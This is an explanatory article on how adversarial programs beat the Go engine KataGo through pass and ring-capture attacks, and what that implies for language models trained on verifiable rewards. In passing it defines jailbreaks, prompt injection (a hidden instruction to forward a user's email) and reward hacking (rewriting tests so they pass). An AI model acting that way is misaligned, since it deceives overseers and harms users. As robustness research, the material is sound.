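# Superhuman but exploitable: what the defeats of Go engines imply for training AI on verifiable rewards

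## What is being claimed about Go engines and verified rewards?

Computers overtook people at the two-player board game Go in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The strongest engine that anyone can download today is KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019. It learned by playing against copies of itself, receiving a signal after each game for a win or a loss, and it easily beats professionals. In 2022 researchers trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that this program wins almost every game against KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

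The second program therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by being a better Go player. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied the program's games and then exploited the same weakness to beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help.

The result is relevant to language models because much of their training now uses rewards that a program computes by checking the model's answer. Like the reward in Go, these rewards don't depend on a fallible judge. One argument from the Go case is that a correct reward produces competence only in the situations that training explores, so language models trained on checked answers probably have gaps like KataGo's.

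### The game and the engines

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same color that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty crossings next to the chain are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other, and the game ends when both pass consecutively.

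A group of stones is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Usually a living group encloses two separate empty points, and the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't be made safe is dead, even while it is still on the board. Good players tend to leave dead groups where they are because both sides know how the fight would end.

The cyclic attack beats KataGo by capturing a ring, a chain of stones that closes on itself around some enemy stones. Like any other chain, a ring is captured whole once the opponent has filled its liberties, both inside and outside. The attacker builds a small group, the engine surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial Policies in Go*, the engine has numerous chances to save its stones and takes none of them. A human beginner who has learned to count liberties can see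 the danger.

KataGo chooses its moves with two learned components and a search procedure. The policy network takes in a board position and assigns a probability to each possible move. The value network estimates the chance of winning from that position. (In KataGo the two are outputs of a single neural network.) The search then explores possible continuations, one new position at a time. At each of the engine's own turns in an imagined line of play, it follows the move $c$ from position $x$ that maximizes

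$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average winning estimate over the positions examined beneath $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions examined so far beneath a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well, and the second favors plausible moves that the search has examined little. The search reverses this rule on the opponent's turns. When the search ends, the engine favors the move with the most positions examined beneath it.

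The usual measure of how much an engine searches is the number of visits, meaning the positions it examines before each move. With no search, the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits. But both terms of the formula depend on the networks. If the value network misjudges a ring in every position along a line of play, averaging over more of those positions repeats the mistake until the search reaches the capture. More visits make the engine harder to beat, but Wang and colleagues still won more often than not against ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

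The networks get their skill from self-play, in which a system learns from games against copies of itself. The policy network learns to match the moves the search preferred, and the value network learns to predict who won. The win signal drives the whole process. It is a reward that records only whether the game was won, and a program computes it exactly from the rules. KataGo also learns to predict a few other things, such as which player will own each point. Those predictions speed up learning but play no part in choosing moves.

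### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs hardest for it. Suppose a multiplication program fails only when both numbers end in 77. On random numbers it errs once in ten thousand tries, so its average-case performance is excellent, but someone who knows the flaw can make it err every time.

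What counts as typical depends on the training distribution, meaning the situations a system meets during training and how often it meets them. Large rings are rare in Go. A commenter on the forum post *There Are Probably No Superhuman Go AIs* estimated that rings whose safety is really in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. An engine can misjudge nearly all of them with almost no effect on its results in ordinary play.

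Game theory has a precise measure of the worst case. The exploitability of a fixed strategy $\pi$ is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, beyond the value $v^*$ that the game has when both sides play optimally:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\pi) - v^*$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the opponent's average payoff. Take rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Optimal play gives each side zero. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each loses a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so that player's exploitability is 0.25. Nobody can compute the figure for a Go engine, because the game has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states. Researchers can only bound it from below, by training an opponent and seeing how much it wins. In these experiments the fixed system under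 attack is the victim, and the system trained to defeat it is the adversary.

The adversary in the Go work is an optimized adversary, a person or process that searches for inputs on which one particular system fails. Another example is a person who tries two hundred phrasings of a forbidden request on a chatbot. In an adaptive attack, the developer first installs a defense and the attacker then works out a way around it. For example, after the first defeats, KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the researchers then retrained their adversary against the improved engine.

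Wu applies the distinction between average and worst case to his own program. In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a July 2024 article in Scientific American, he said that strong Go engines are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks, said in the same article that his team had started to write "typically superhuman". The two descriptions agree, and both avoid what "superhuman" alone suggests, that a person has no chance against the engine however they play.

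### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards from a program that checks its answers. In mathematics, a language model attempts a problem many times, the program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the model's program must pass. The verifier is the program, test suite or other model that decides whether an answer earns the reward.

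The main alternative to verified rewards is human judgment. People compare two answers and say which they prefer, and often a second model learns to imitate their preferences so that it can grade more answers than people could read. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. A rater who cannot follow an argument will tend to reward whatever looks convincing, which worries people who expect AI systems to become smarter than their raters. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that if the "helper AI" that grades a system in training has exploitable weaknesses, the system can score higher by exploiting them than by doing its task.

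A sound verifier seems to avoid both problems. A program that checks formal proofs line by line rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is, and its user doesn't need to understand the proof. Go seemed to show that this approach works, because KataGo surpassed every human player without anyone having to grade its moves. If exact rewards produced systems that were reliable as well as brilliant, they would solve part of the problem of supervising superhuman AI, at least for tasks with checkable answers. The Go defeats matter because they show that a system can be brilliant but unreliable even when its reward is as accurate as possible.

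Language models already fail in two ways that can be compared to KataGo's defeats, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In both, an outsider chooses the input. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a poison, then explain it when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model will obey it as an instruction. For example, an assistant summarizing a web page might follow a hidden instruction to forward the user's email.

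Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. For example, a coding model that should fix a bug might rewrite the tests so that they pass. This requires no outside attacker, because the model in training attacks the verifier.

### The argument and where people dispute it

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The reward that trained the Go engines was exact.
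2. The engines became superhuman.
3. They remained cheaply exploitable.
4. So an exact reward does not secure good worst-case performance.
5. Verifiable-reward training of language models shares the relevant features of Go training.
6. So similar gaps should be expected in language models trained that way.

Premise 1 is nearly uncontroversial, though some Go players denied that an early version of the attack had really defeated KataGo. That version tricked KataGo into passing too soon, and it won only because computer rules score the final board mechanically, whereas human players would have agreed that certain stones were dead. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and that they had configured it to use. The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, which captures the stones outright.

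The dispute over premise 2 is mostly about what "superhuman" means. *There Are Probably No Superhuman Go AIs* denies the premise in its title, and the denial is correct if "superhuman" means that no human can win. The argument needs only Wu's weaker sense, superhuman on average, and the evidence for that is very strong. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo by two games to one. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, said that he had two stones placed on the board in advance in his first win. He had the same head start in the deciding game. It was worth 18.5 points, according to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on the Yonhap news agency, which also said that people in the Go world had thought beforehand that even one win would be a success. The best human player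 therefore needs a large advantage to compete with KataGo in ordinary play, whereas Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, has beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a head start of nine stones.

The facts behind premise 3 are solid. Wu confirmed the weakness independently, and other players have reproduced the attack against several engines besides KataGo. "Cheaply" needs a qualification, because finding the attack took a lot of computation by everyday standards. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one data-center graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Copying the attack takes a person only some study. It is harder to tell from public reports whether today's engines are still vulnerable. A user-uploaded post on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reports that the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August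 2026 that people can beat the best Go AI by "playing dumb", even when they give it nine stones. The post names no engine version and includes no game records, so it is weak evidence about current engines.

Step 4 follows if it is read modestly. A single counterexample refutes the claim that an exact reward guarantees good worst-case play. It does not show that exactness did harm, or that more or different training on the same reward would fail. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training fell short of that ideal, and the reasons matter for the rest of the argument.

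Most of the disagreement concerns premise 5. Part of the case for it is that robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go. Tseng and colleagues note that the engines far exceed human ability, that an attacker can make only legal moves, and that the game is adversarial, which means training for strength should also improve robustness. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text and mostly trains on problems with no opponent. If robustness did not emerge in Go, one would not expect it to emerge on its own in a messier setting.

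But Wang and colleagues allowed that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely cause, and a language model solving a math problem has no opponent. It also starts from an enormous body of human writing, whereas KataGo started from scratch. These differences could leave language models with fewer gaps, or just with different ones. In 2024, Gleave compared the problem to jailbreaks and saw little near-term prospect of fixing it in ChatGPT if researchers could not fix it in a domain as simple as Go. That supports premise 5 only indirectly, because exact verifiers do not usually score refusals of harmful requests.

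The conclusion is therefore uncertain too, and the word "similar" in it can be read weakly or strongly. The weak reading is that a model with excellent average scores still fails badly on some inputs, which is likely true of almost any trained system. The strong reading adds that an attacker can find such inputs with modest resources, that they work reliably, and that they survive attempts at repair, as the ring attack on KataGo did. Only the strong reading would make the Go results a specific warning about verifiable rewards. Someone who accepts it may still object that deployed systems seldom face opponents who search for their weaknesses. That would make the weaknesses matter less, but they would still exist.

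## What does training on wins teach a Go engine, and what does it leave out?

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a KataGo training run that began with random moves and reached superhuman strength within 19 days, on at most 28 graphics processors. In that time the system played 4.2 million games against itself and kept about 241 million positions as training data. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained with roughly thirty times as much computation, but with the same kind of training, which follows the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go.

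### One cycle of training

A cycle starts with the current network playing a game against itself. On about a quarter of its turns it searches thoroughly, examining 600 positions early in the run and 1,000 later. On the other turns it examines only 100 to 200. Only the thoroughly searched turns go into the training data. Wu split the turns this way because the value network gets just one result per game, however long the game is, and so benefits from many quick games. The policy network learns from every recorded move, but it learns little unless the search was deep enough to produce a different answer from the network's own.

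The thorough searches mix the policy network's probabilities with random noise, three parts to one, and give every move they try a minimum number of visits. Without these measures, the search might never examine a good move that the network gives a low probability, or might drop it after one poor estimate.

Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds better positions than expected after it and makes 60% of its visits there. The system stores the position with these visit shares, after subtracting visits due only to the noise. Training then pushes the network's 10% toward 60%, so the next search in a similar position starts from a better guess. When the game ends, a program counts the score and labels every stored position with the result. The value network learns to predict that label.

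Training draws positions at random from a window of recent data, which grew from 250,000 positions to about 22 million over the run. The system periodically tests a new candidate network against the current one. If the candidate wins at least 100 of 200 games, it replaces the current network and plays the next games.

KataGo's one departure from a pure win signal is that its search also gives some weight to the predicted margin of victory, which makes the engine more useful for analyzing human games and for handicap play. Apart from this score prediction, KataGo's extra predictions play no part in choosing moves. The rules determine the margin as exactly as the result, so the reward still doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

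### The loss is an average over positions

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the networks' predictions are from the stored results and visit shares. Without the terms for the extra predictions, Wu's loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[-c_g\sum_{r} z_s(r)\log \hat z_\theta(r\mid s)-\sum_m \pi_s(m)\log\hat\pi_\theta(m\mid s)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

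$\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $D$ is the distribution of positions $s$ in the window of recent self-play games. In the first sum, $r$ is a win or a loss, $z_s(r)$ is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other, and $\hat z_\theta$ is the predicted probability. In the second sum, $\pi_s(m)$ is move $m$'s share of the search visits, and $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the policy network's probability for that move. The constant $c_g$ balances the two sums, and the last term keeps the numbers in $\theta$ small.

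Each training step changes $\theta$ in a direction that lowers the loss. If $\ell_\theta(s)$ stands for the expression in brackets, that direction depends on

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s D(s)\,\nabla \ell_\theta(s) + 2c\,\theta$$

If self-play never reaches a position, $D(s)$ is zero and that position's term drops out of the sum. The network could misjudge the position completely without affecting training.

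KataGo handles nearly all middle-game positions well, even though almost every one is new. The network uses the same numbers $\theta$ for all positions, so what it learns from one carries over to others that resemble it. The risk is in positions where what carries over is wrong. For example, training on ordinary chains might teach a shortcut for judging safety that works on them but fails on rings. If $D$ contains no rings, the shortcut has the same loss as a correct rule. KataGo's input marks every chain with one, two or three liberties, but an engine has to recognize the danger well before a chain has so few.

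In smaller games, self-play covers the possible positions unevenly. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on board games such as Connect Four and counted how often each position came up. When they ranked the positions from most to least common, the frequency of the $n$th position fell roughly as $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.0, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With $\alpha = 1$, the ten-thousandth most common position occurs a ten-thousandth as often as the most common one. Most of the positions seen in training came up only once. The pattern seems to come from the branching of the game more than from how the players choose moves, because random play produces it too.

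Neumann and Gros also compared the networks' value predictions in Connect Four with exact answers from a solver. The predictions were worse for rare positions than for common ones, even though the rare ones were much easier to solve because they tend to come late in the game, when few continuations remain. In Oware, a game of capturing seeds, the largest networks got better at late positions and worse at openings, and they played worse overall than smaller ones. These were simple networks on small boards, so the numbers may not carry over to Go, but the exponent is close to the one other researchers measured in human Go games.

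A developer can widen $D$ on purpose. Wu did so because he wanted KataGo to be able to analyze amateur games, including the strange positions that arise when both sides have played badly. In his run, 5% of games gave Black extra moves at the start, and another 5% had highly unusual openings. At 2.5% of positions, the system branched off to try an alternative move it might not otherwise have played. Developers can also restart games from saved positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes one such method, targeted search control, as a way to explore beyond the usual openings.

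However, random deviations rarely find long plans. If a plan takes ten moves in a row and the engine plays each of them one time in twenty, the whole plan comes up about once in ten trillion games. The engine also gets no partial credit, because a half-finished plan usually looks like a series of bad moves.

### A flaw in one game out of 100,000

A Go engine could have a single flaw that appears in one of every 100,000 self-play games and always loses the game for the side that suffers from it. If the engine would otherwise have won those games, the flaw lowers its average win rate by 0.001 percentage points. But an opponent who can steer every game into the flaw wins every game, and one who manages it half the time wins at least half, without needing to be good at anything else.

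Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this flaw. KataGo's 200-game test would include a game with the flaw about once in 500 tests. To detect a difference of 0.001 percentage points between two nearly equal engines, a tester would need about ten billion games, over two thousand times as many as KataGo played in its whole first run. (After $n$ games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. It has to shrink to about half the difference one wants to detect.)

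The flaw would appear in about 42 of the 4.2 million training games, and the window of recent data would hold about four of those games at a time. Suppose the value network gives the eventual loser a 95% chance of winning throughout such a game. Correcting this to 95% for the eventual winner would reduce the prediction error, $-\log \hat z$, by about 2.9 in each position of the game, but by only about 0.00003 when averaged over all the training data. If the network could instead reduce its average error by 0.0001 by getting slightly better at ordinary positions, training would favor that change even if it left the flaw in place.

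Rings are probably more common than this imaginary flaw. If the estimate of fewer than one game in a thousand held for self-play, KataGo's first run could have included up to about 4,200 games with doubtful rings. That should be enough for a network to learn something about them, so rarity is at most part of the explanation. What the network learns from the rings in its training games also matters.

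### Why self-play might have been enough

Go engines train by playing against copies of themselves rather than on a fixed set of positions, so their opponent improves as they do and exploits any mistake it can find. If one copy of KataGo happens to find a way to capture the other's stones, it wins the game. The policy network then learns the winning moves, and the value network learns that such stones are in danger. Wang and colleagues therefore expected that self-play had already found the easy exploits and made KataGo immune to them.

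Game theory offers a stronger reason for optimism. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, and in such games an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In 1951 George Brown proposed a procedure for finding an equilibrium, called fictitious play. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the mixture of strategies the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) recounts this history.

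The word "average" matters here, as rock-paper-scissors shows. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) works out what happens when both players start with rock. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The best reply to that mixture gains only about 0.02 points per round, and the gain halves by 3,600 rounds. But because both players repeat the same choice in long runs, someone who copied a player's current choice instead of the average would lose every round to an opponent who noticed.

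*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extended fictitious play to games that unfold over many moves. One version covers every state of the game in every round, and Robinson's guarantee still holds for it. The other version learns from sampled games, as Go engines do. Its theory allows imperfect best responses if their errors shrink toward zero during training, and the players must explore enough to learn those responses. In experiments on small poker games, both versions approached equilibrium.

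A third argument for optimism concerns Go itself. A game is transitive if beating a player implies beating everyone that player beats. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy grow more transitive as skill rises. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near the tip, where the stronger player wins. If KataGo is near the tip, a weak player with an odd style should have no chance against it.

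Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go has a wide middle, with a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Their proof uses strategies that no person would play. Each player first encodes its identity by placing stones on its own half of the board. Both then look up the intended winner in a shared table, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this size.

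To test the idea near the highest level of play, the researchers sampled about 1,000 programs per game, varying how far each one searched and its random choices. They grouped the programs by strength and found that the largest groups were of medium strength and the groups at the top were small. For Go, they used a 3×3 board.

### Where the guarantees run out

KataGo's training meets only some of the conditions for convergence. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, as the theorems require. No information is hidden, so a single network could in principle play perfectly without randomizing. But the theorems concern the average of all past strategies, while KataGo trains against its current network and keeps the latest one. It does average the weights of recent snapshots, which smooths the training but is not the same as mixing strategies. Nobody has proved that the latest network in such a run becomes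 unexploitable.

KataGo also can't compute best responses, or anything provably close to them, because Go has far too many states to examine every one. Instead, it searches several hundred positions per move and trains a network of limited size on the results. The errors in its approximate best responses probably shrink on positions that come up often, but there is no reason to expect them to shrink on the others. Convergence requires the responses to become accurate against anything an opponent might do.

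Even perfect fictitious play could take too long to converge. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that exploitability always falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Yuanhao Wang refuted this with a ten-choice game in which exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$, and ties between best responses don't cause the slowdown. Abernethy and colleagues then showed that convergence can be even slower. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they built a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ choices in which exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/k}$. At $k=8$ the game has 76 choices, and halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, and convergence may well be faster in Go. But even with a proof that training eventually converges, we would know little about how exploitable an engine is after a few months or years of training.

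Cycles can also make a test of progress misleading. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions. KataGo's 200-game test relies on this assumption, since the candidate plays only the current network. In rock-paper-scissors, a system that started with rock could switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and pass such a test all three times without improving overall.

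Few games are as circular as that. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game of this general kind is the sum of a transitive part, in which results depend only on the difference between two ratings, and a cyclic part, in which each player's advantages and disadvantages cancel out. A large enough cyclic part can let a weak player beat a strong one. Take three players A, B and C with ratings of 2, 1 and 0, where the difference in ratings is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. On ratings alone, A beats C 88% of the time. Now add a cyclic advantage of 2.5 for A against B, for B against C, and for C against A:

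| Pairing | From ratings | From the cycle | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | +2.5 | +3.5 | A wins 97% |
| B against C | +1 | +2.5 | +3.5 | B wins 97% |
| A against C | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | C wins 62% |

Among KataGo, a human amateur and the researchers' adversary, KataGo has the best average record and the adversary has the worst, yet the adversary usually beats KataGo.

Whether this contradicts the spinning top hypothesis depends on how strictly the hypothesis is read. In its simplest mathematical form, strategies lie in layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Any cycle must then fit inside a single layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledged that real games don't fit this form exactly and used a looser version, in which a stronger group as a whole does at least as well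 as a weaker one. That version allows an individual weak strategy to beat a strong one. The hypothesis also concerns what happens as play approaches perfection, and an engine can be far better than any human and still far from perfect.

The evidence for the hypothesis could not have ruled out the Go attack, because the sampled board-game programs were general-purpose players of varying strength and none had trained to beat a particular opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is better. Until 2022, Go looked transitive in the same way, because in the public record KataGo beat professionals and professionals beat amateurs.

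The remaining problem is that the opponent in self-play has the same blind spots as the engine. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. It can also corrupt the lesson that the value network draws from a game. The label on a position records who won the game that the two copies went on to play, which is not always the player who would have won with best play. In the long run, the prediction that minimizes the loss is

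$$\hat z(\text{win}\mid s)=P(\text{the player to move wins from } s \text{ when both sides play like the engine})$$

Suppose one copy of the engine has built a ring that the other could capture by force. Both copies evaluate the ring as safe, so the opponent plays elsewhere, the ring survives and its owner wins. The position is then labeled a win for the owner in the value network's training data, even though correct play by the opponent would have won the game. If the opponent finds the capture in only two of every hundred such games and the owner wins the rest, the prediction that best fits the data is a 98% chance that the owner wins.

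Search can break this pattern only if it looks far enough ahead to find the capture, and the networks that misjudge the ring also guide which moves the search examines. Until the search finds the capture, more games of the same kind reinforce the mistake. An opponent that didn't share the mistake would attack the ring, and the game would then count as a loss under the same win signal.

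## How were superhuman Go engines beaten?

Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that didn't share KataGo's mistakes, so they trained the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, which no longer learned from its games. The adversary could feed any board position into KataGo's network and read the output, but it did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

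### Training a program to beat one opponent

The adversary trained through the same cycle of search and imitation as KataGo, but only on its own turns, because training on the victim's moves as well would have made it play like KataGo. Its network started with random numbers and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40. A random network loses almost every game against a strong engine, and it can't learn from the result alone if that result never changes. The adversary could still learn from its losses because it also trained on KataGo's extra predictions.

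The main change was to the search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that the searching engine considers best. The adversary's search instead drew each of the victim's replies at random, using the probabilities from the victim's own policy network. Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim responds. An ordinary search finds the response and rejects the move. But if the victim's network gives a 90% probability to ignoring the trap, the adversary's search values the move at

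$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9$$

and will probably play it.

This method treats the victim as a player that doesn't search, so it underestimates victims that do. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search each time it simulates a victim's move. That version predicts the victim's replies better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search, so they trained with the first method.

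The adversary started against weak opponents and moved on to stronger ones. KataGo's developers have published snapshots of the network from throughout its training. For the cyclic attack, the adversary's first opponent was an early, small network playing without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later snapshot, through eleven networks in all. It then faced the strongest network using search, with 2 visits per move, then 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. At these stages it had to win three quarters of its games before moving on.

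A better Go program would also beat KataGo, so a win alone would not have revealed a specific weakness. The researchers therefore wanted an adversary that took much less compute to train than KataGo and that lost to players KataGo beats.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one data-center graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

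The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones inside KataGo's area. Those stones would have died if play had continued. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

Gleave and colleagues explain that when the computer then scores the board, it removes only stones that are certain to be dead whatever the players do. The scattered stones don't meet that standard, so they stay on the board. A region of empty points counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other color. KataGo therefore gets no points for the empty regions that the scattered stones touch, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

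Some Go players dismissed this win as a scoring technicality. Some people suggested that KataGo had passed the way a human player does when a game is clearly over. KataGo has optional settings for passing this way, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off. The rules they used were also at least as common in KataGo's training as any others. Wu estimated their share at between a few percent and 20%, depending on which small variations are counted.

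KataGo badly misjudged these positions. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and it predicted a win by 135 points on average. It actually lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost exactly, so a neural network was capable of judging these positions accurately.

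But this flaw was easy to fix. With 8 visits per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, and with 32 visits the attack stopped working. A hand-coded patch also fixed it, by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The patched engine won all 1,000 games against the adversary and was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it. The patch did create a small weakness, because it forces the engine to move when it should pass in certain standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones.

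### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, and KataGo overlooked that these could be captured almost immediately. This hardly ever worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because a modest search is enough to find a capture that close. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly built rings, and near 500 million it began to beat KataGo with search, using rings whose capture was more moves away.

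The finished adversary had these results:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary made 600 visits per move in these games, so KataGo examined up to 17,000 times as many positions. The rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. KataGo also split the ten-million-visit search across 1,024 parallel threads to save time, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

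Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because simulating a victim that searches heavily takes a lot of computation per game. A snapshot from about halfway through training, at 7.6% of KataGo's computation, did nearly as well, winning 94% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits.

More search helps KataGo only if the search extends far enough ahead to reach the capture. For each of ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, the team's Go expert picked out the last position in which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

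The finished adversary set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's wins. The researchers also took five positions from its wins against KataGo at one million visits and let KataGo examine a billion positions in each, but KataGo still chose a losing move every time.

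### One game, from opening to capture

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened badly. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary starts building a small square of four stones, which is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it mostly plays near the edge and leaves the center to KataGo. The researchers suspect this helps later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

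At move 74, the adversary starts using the dead stones as the core of a trap. Over more than a hundred moves, it leads KataGo into forming a ring around them and gradually surrounds the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring and win by a huge margin, but it plays elsewhere. After the adversary's move 189, KataGo can no longer save it. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo can't make up the loss.

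In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. It often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the position has become hopeless. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

The attack sometimes fails. The team examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in each it had built a ring or was one stone short. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo escape, partly because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as a player without search, which would have kept ignoring the danger. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game.

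### Amateurs beat the adversary

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The scores come from *Human games*, a page of game records published by FAR AI, the research organization where several of the team worked. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

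The adversary was at a disadvantage in its games against people because its search predicted KataGo's replies, not a person's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary does poorly even against some versions of KataGo, including an early, weak network. They attribute this to the network making many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, some of which happen to save its stones.

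The cyclic adversary's success seems to depend on the ring it builds, not just on strange play. The researchers wrote simple programs that played random moves, filled in the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves. These programs almost never beat the patched KataGo, even when the engine didn't search. The cyclic adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which are also the only boards on which it builds rings.

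### Other engines and human attackers

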